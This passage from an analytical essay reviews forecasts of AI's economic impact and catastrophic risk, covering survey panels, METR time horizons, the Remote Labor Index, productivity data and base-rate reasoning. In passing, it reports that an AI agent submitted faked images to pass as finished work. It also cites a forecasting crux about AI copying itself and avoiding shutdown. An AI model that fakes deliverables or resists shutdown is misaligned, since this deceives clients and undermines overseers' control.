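| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10, which would make it more important than electricity.

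These are modest changes for nine months in which AI kept beating forecasts. Of the experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. People who think AI's impact depends more on adoption and bottlenecks than on how fast AI improves may not change their view of its impact much when it improves faster than expected. The scale is also vague enough that people could still disagree in 2040 about which level AI had reached.

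The panel's forecasts of capability were soon out of date. In April and May 2026, it predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### What AI could do by late 2026

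METR's usual measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, going by how long a skilled person would take. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which multiplies them by ten in a year:

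$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

Even specialists who follow this measure closely have been surprised. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this much too conservative, because a new model had raised the time horizon from about 5 hours to about 12. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. If November's figure of 27 hours is comparable, Cotra's original forecast was quite good.

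Trends of this kind can stop abruptly. Brooks gives the example of the iPod, whose storage at a given price grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Doubling every year from there would have led to 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Storage stopped growing because people had room for all their music. Employers are unlikely to lose interest in AI that can do longer tasks, but the cost of computing or a shortage of good training tasks could still slow progress.

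METR's tasks are mostly in software. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best AI succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

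Part of the rise up to July came from the software around the model. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening each file and sending faulty work back. The July winner also had a budget of up to \$150 per project, compared with \$50 for its rivals. A firm could pay for these things too, so the result is still real, but it shows that progress can come from more than better models.

But AI could not reliably judge this work. An automatic judge overestimated one model's success almost threefold. In one project, an agent submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model itself. A client therefore has to inspect every project to find the 41% that are acceptable, so Frey's verification tax is likely to be high for this kind of work.

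AI is still weak at harder judgements. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train AI largely on problems that a computer can mark, so it has had less training on work where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm.

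Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research. In February 2026, AI failed every task that one Epoch researcher set. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that by October the best models met 65% of the requirements on a larger collection of tasks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none reached the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A report that meets two thirds of the requirements may save its author a lot of time, but someone still has to finish it.

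### What has happened to output

AI companies' revenue has grown almost as fast as the test scores. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic took in \$17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with \$1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue is good evidence that customers use AI, because they seldom keep paying large sums for something they ignore, but it is weaker evidence of impact. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached \$100 billion a year in revenue, which equals only about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. To add 1% to GDP, AI would have to be worth several times what those customers pay for it.

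American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the 1.3% a year in the decade after 2004, but slower than the 2.8% a year during the computer boom. Growth was at the low end of its range over the past two years, so it did not speed up as AI improved.

Some of the recent growth in output per hour may come from firms running their staff and machines harder, as they tend to in a boom, rather than from better technology. Frey cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that tries to remove this effect. By that measure, output per hour grew by only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, while the ordinary measure rose at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter. The adjustment is uncertain because economists can't directly observe how hard people work.

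Very few estimates isolate AI's contribution to productivity growth. Bick, Blandin and Deming, who track how many Americans use generative AI, asked workers how much time it saved them. They calculated that it could have raised output per hour by up to 1.3% between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and mid-2025, or about half a percentage point a year. Over the same period, productivity grew about 0.7 points a year faster than it had in the late 2010s, so on this estimate AI could explain most of the improvement. The Federal Reserve staff paper, however, attributed the improvement mainly to older causes.

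The estimate depends on workers knowing how much time they save and using it to produce more. They may misjudge the time saved. In the trial where AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. And an employee who finishes early may go home, which benefits the employee but adds nothing to output.

GDP figures are more impressive, but they measure output, not how useful AI is. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios, which attributed the government's upward revision partly to business investment in AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if nobody later finds the AI useful. Railway companies likewise added to output by laying track, including track that few people needed.

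Nobody has settled how much growth comes from this construction. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers, related equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of GDP. The figure covers much more than AI, and it does not subtract imports. If a company spends \$100 million on a data centre, including \$60 million on imported chips and equipment, American output rises by \$40 million. Furman also thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have raised growth elsewhere in the economy, perhaps making up about half of the difference.

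### Could the statistics detect AI's impact?

Test scores have improved much faster than output, but the size of the gap is misleading. Hong and colleagues point out that developers choose benchmarks to measure progress at the edge of what AI can do, prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and sometimes train models for the test. Scores on such a benchmark can rise from 2% to 94% while most work in an ordinary office stays the same. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tests reduce this problem but also show rapid progress, so flawed tests can't explain the whole gap.

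Productivity statistics are too noisy to reveal a modest effect quickly. Suppose that growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.25 percentage points, and that AI adds $\delta$ points to it. The effect stands out from the noise, by the usual test of two standard errors, after about

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

years. If AI adds half a point a year, that takes 25 years. If it adds 2.5 points, one year is enough. The American figures up to September 2026 are therefore good evidence that AI was not yet adding several points to productivity growth. They can't distinguish an effect of half a point from none, although half a point a year would eventually make people much richer. Detailed studies of firms and occupations can find such an effect sooner.

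The figures also cannot show whether AI's impact is late or will stay small, since both would look the same at this stage. Forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026 were right, but they would have been right in either case. It is also too early to judge Amodei's best-known forecast about jobs. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030.

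The latest AI capabilities also arrived after the period covered by the latest output figures. The 2.1% growth in productivity is for the year to September 2026. At the start of those twelve months, the best AI could complete about one freelance project in forty, and in July it could complete one in six. The model that completed two in five came out in November, so the first full quarter in which it could affect productivity figures will be the first quarter of 2027.

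## How much should the historical record count in a forecast about AI?

No earlier technology has brought explosive growth, which is a good reason to start with a low probability that AI agents will. How low depends on which past technologies a forecaster counts and whether AI shares the limits that held them back. The Forecasting Research Institute has measured how much forecasters disagree on such questions, and has twice brought the two sides together to persuade each other, with little success.

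### Forecasts of growth before 2100

The institute's 2022 tournament asked how likely it was that, in some year by 2100, world output would exceed its previous annual peak by more than 15%. According to an August 2026 essay in Asterisk, the median superforecaster began at 5% and ended at 2.5%, while the median AI expert stayed at 25%. They had four months to discuss the questions, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Prizes for accuracy might have to wait until 2100, so the organisers also rewarded people who correctly predicted the other group's forecasts, which is hard to do without understanding that group's arguments.

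The experts' 25% is much weaker evidence than it looks. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that it comes from only five people. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in a survey after the tournament, their median was 5%, not far above the 3% among 78 superforecasters. But the survey did not reward careful answers, and the experts' answers were inconsistent. They put the chance of such growth by 2070 at 15%, three times their figure for 2100, even though the period to 2100 includes the years before 2070. The superforecasters' low figure is much better established, and Hadshar gives their final median as 2.75%.

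Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that four months of discussion changed so little because people can look for evidence that confirms what they already think, without much risk of embarrassment, when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if AI were much more dangerous later, when it is more capable.

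### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, this time on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below \$1 trillion a year. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, meaning joint research by people who disagree, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

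The institute chose participants because they disagreed. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

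The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with the concerned group's change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Because the institute recruited from the two extremes, the gap between 0.12% and 20% overstates how divided informed people are in general. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The tournament also had a selection problem, because participants volunteered. The organisers advertised on the effective altruism movement's main forum, and people who already worried about such threats were probably more likely to respond.

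Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. AI's economic effects in the next few years were not a strong crux, so most of this disagreement would remain after either a productivity boom or flat growth by 2030.

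### Slow change or a new species

The two groups drew on different parts of history. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which would make a rapid end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group compared advanced AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, as when humans reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out.

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or a large fall in population or well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement is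 therefore about how soon AI will have its largest effects.

Change has been slow in most years, but people have carried out nearly all the change on record, and its speed has depended on how quickly they learn, build and persuade each other. A forecaster who expects machines to do much of that work has less reason to expect the same speed.

The species comparison has weaknesses too. The hundreds of extinctions it draws on all followed the arrival of one intelligent species, so for this purpose they count as a single case. Rats, dogs and cattle have multiplied alongside humans. Most of Africa's large mammals also survived, perhaps because they had evolved together with people and learned to avoid them. And people design AI systems, test them and decide how many to release, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. The comparison is better evidence for the narrower point that a more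 capable species can wipe out others without wanting to, since hunters had no reason to want the animals they ate to disappear.

### Counting past technologies

A calculation shows how much the choice of past cases matters. Suppose that a forecaster lists 25 major technologies, none of which brought explosive growth. It would be rash to conclude that the chance for the next one is zero. A rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a more cautious answer. If something happened in $s$ of $n$ cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is

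$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule assumes that, before looking at any cases, the forecaster considered every possible frequency equally likely. For 0 out of 25 cases, it gives a probability of 1/27, or about 4%.

The forecaster then considers the evidence about AI itself. Suppose that this evidence is ten times likelier if AI will bring explosive growth than if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the odds by ten:

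$$\frac{1}{26} \times 10 = \frac{10}{26}, \qquad \frac{10}{10+26} \approx 28\%$$

A factor of ten requires strong evidence. Rapid technical progress alone is not enough, because genome sequencing and chip manufacturing also became vastly cheaper without explosive growth. A forecaster also cannot multiply a factor for each impressive result in mathematics, programming and hacking, because those results are not independent. AI agents taking over whole occupations, with nobody checking their work, would be much better evidence. With a factor of three, the resulting probability is about 10%.

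Changing the reference class moves the answer even more. The counts in this table are illustrative, because nobody has an agreed list of technologies.

| Reference class | Cases where growth became much faster | Chance for the next case | After evidence ten times likelier if AI is an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable inventions of every kind | 0 of 500 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Major technologies | 0 of 25 | 4% | 28% |
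| General-purpose technologies | 0 of 8 | 10% | 53% |
| Technologies that can do nearly all human work | 0 of 0 | 50% | 91% |
| Farming and industrialisation | 2 of 2 | 75% | 97% |

The last row counts a large acceleration from a low starting rate, not growth of 20% a year. Metaculus gives rough figures of 0.1% a year for world growth before 1700 and 1% after 1850, a tenfold rise that took about 150 years. This row is also the easiest to skew by choosing which technologies to count. Farming and industrialisation are on the list only because growth sped up, and a fair list would include writing, money and printing, which must have seemed just as important at the time. The 50% in the row above reflects ignorance, not evidence that AI is special, because Laplace's rule gives 50% to anything that nobody has ever tried.

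The right-hand column can also lead a forecaster to count the same fact twice. A forecaster who leaves electricity off the list because, unlike AI agents, it can't act on its own has already taken that difference into account, and would be wrong to use it again as evidence for a factor of ten.

The forecaster could count years instead of technologies. If $n$ years have passed without world growth above 15%, Laplace's rule gives the chance of at least one such year in the next $m$ as

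$$1 - \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

The "historical base rate" depends on how far back a forecaster counts. For the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, counting back 200 years gives 28%, and counting back 2,000 years gives about 4%. The first figure is close to the AI experts' forecast in the tournament and the second to the superforecasters', although both come from the same unbroken record of slower growth.

A count of successes also leaves out how large each impact was. Coyle notes that the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, taking it to around 5% a year. A technology could add several times as much to growth as broadband did and still fall far short of producing explosive growth.

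### When a base rate stops applying

People have often said that this time is different, and they have usually been wrong, although they were often right that the technology had a new feature. Nuclear fuel was cheap, but that didn't make power stations cheap to build. The internet made copying information almost free, but people still had to do most of the economy's work. A new feature makes a technology an exception only if it removes the cause of the earlier shortfalls.

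The historical record can occasionally mislead forecasters. Before about 1800, better farming and tools mostly led to larger populations, so people on average stayed about as poor as before. An economist in 1750 could have listed 25 important inventions, none of which had brought lasting growth in income per person, and used Laplace's rule to estimate a 4% chance that the next wave of inventions would. The record was accurate, but population growth was about to stop cancelling out the gains, as output began to grow faster than population and families later had fewer children. The same forecast would have been right in almost any earlier century, so the record deserved some weight even in 1750.

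A forecaster can separate the part of the question that history informs from the part it doesn't. Let $q$ be the chance that AI comes to do nearly all the work people do, $r$ the chance of explosive growth if it does, and $b$ the chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is

$$qr + (1-q)b$$

Past technologies are a good guide to $b$, since all of them left most work to people, but they provide little evidence about $q$ or $r$. In their review of growth models, Erdil and Besiroglu put $r$ at roughly 50% by 2100. If $b$ is 4%, the overall chance is about 9% when $q$ is 10%, and about 32% when $q$ is 60%.

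In Hadshar's survey figures, the superforecasters gave a median 13% chance that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much as if it had. They gave a median 3.8% chance to growth above 15% by then. Taken at face value, these medians imply that $r$ is at most about 30%. The AI experts' figures of 20% and 15% allow $r$ to be as high as 75%. The groups were therefore much closer on whether AI would replace labour than on whether growth would follow.

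Economists give history a lot of weight even when they imagine very capable AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks and just as cheap and reliable, and that robots can help in any home or factory. The economists still forecast that the American economy would grow only 3.5% a year, a rate it also reached after the Second World War.

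Economists said their ordinary forecasts stayed near the trend because of historical base rates, the economic effects of earlier general-purpose technologies, slow adoption and shortages of infrastructure. If robots could work in any factory, those base rates would be poor support for the typical forecast of 3.5%, which would have to rest on slow adoption and on the few tasks that still needed people. The researchers had reminded the economists that regulation and practical difficulties could delay the use of such systems, and a typical forecast of 3.5% doesn't mean that the economists ruled out something far higher.

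The same survey, in which Karger and colleagues questioned economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters, found more disagreement within the groups than between them. Most of the disagreement about the long run concerned what very capable AI would do to the economy rather than how fast AI would improve. A chart by the economist Tom Cunningham, reproduced in Asterisk, shows a sharper divide, with nearly all the economists expecting AI to add less than 3 percentage points to growth and some AI insiders expecting as much as 30. But people who publish forecasts may hold stronger views than their colleagues.

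### Are the arguments too weak to persuade anyone?

In the Asterisk essay, a sceptic who debated explosive growth with Besiroglu in 2023 concludes that both sides' arguments are weak evidence. People should change their minds only a little in response to weak evidence, so their starting beliefs largely determine their conclusions. Those beliefs come from a lifetime of experience that has had very little to do with AI.

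Under Bayes' rule, moving a sceptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Few arguments about unprecedented events provide evidence that strong, and the economic models are too sensitive to their inputs to do much better.

However, an argument's failure to persuade people doesn't reliably show that it is weak. The essay admits that this reasoning is circular if a strong argument just means one that changes minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people may also ignore good arguments. The tournament's superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress over the following three years, so at least some of the arguments for faster progress deserved more weight than they received.

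AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) is more hopeful. It traces the range of growth forecasts to three assumptions, each of which leads to predictions that people can already test. Coey attributes the disagreement to bottlenecks, which researchers can also study inside firms. If these accounts are right, the results of such research will do more than debate to narrow the disagreement.

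There are signs that this has begun. In 2022 the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel was asked about a more demanding standard, an AI that outperforms skilled professionals in every kind of non-physical work. If such an AI arrives before 2100, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050. The two groups also gave almost the same chances of AI ranking with electricity by 2040 (34% and 35%) or with agriculture (23% and 24%). The panel's members and questions differ from the tournament's, so the two sets of forecasts aren't directly comparable. The panel's results also don't show that the groups now agree about growth or catastrophe.

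### From economic impact to severe harm

AI could do severe harm even if the sceptics are right that it will add little to growth, because growth and catastrophe have different causes. Acemoglu, for example, expects AI to raise productivity very little. Yet in posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he calls current AI "distorted intelligence" and says it is obvious that models are doing things misaligned with human objectives.

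Nuclear technology is the clearest precedent. Nuclear power fell far short of its forecasts, but a critic who correctly predicted this in 1972 would have learned nothing about the chance of nuclear war. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice the 2.1% they gave for AI doing so. A few thousand nuclear weapons are enough to cause that harm, without any commercial adoption. AI agents can also take harmful actions that nobody requested, even if few firms have adopted them.

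Growth also depends on the average effect of millions of ordinary uses, while a single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If a technology has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance over 75 years is about 7%. People would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 0.1%, by the same calculation as for fatal accidents in driverless cars. A few decades of disappointing productivity figures can't give them that confidence. The historical record also couldn't include human extinction, however dangerous the past had been, because people must have survived to examine it.

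The reason for AI's small economic impact also matters. If firms use AI little because it can't do much, that weakness also limits the harm it can do. A small impact is much less reassuring if AI is highly capable but hospitals and banks are slow to adopt it. The gap in 2026 between AI's test results and its effect on output suggests that slow adoption is at least part of the reason. Slow adoption still offers some protection, because an AI that doesn't run power stations or payment systems has fewer ways to cause a disaster, and people have more time to find its faults.

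Sceptics can also point to a long record of failed warnings. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but it cannot by itself justify a probability as low as 0.12%. By Laplace's rule, that would require about 830 harmless cases. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had other reasons, including that killing every human would be difficult even for a very advanced AI and that society would respond to the danger.

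Some of those reasons apply much less to disasters that leave survivors. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project put extinction at perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Several sceptics also found even their own low estimates worryingly high. One wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.
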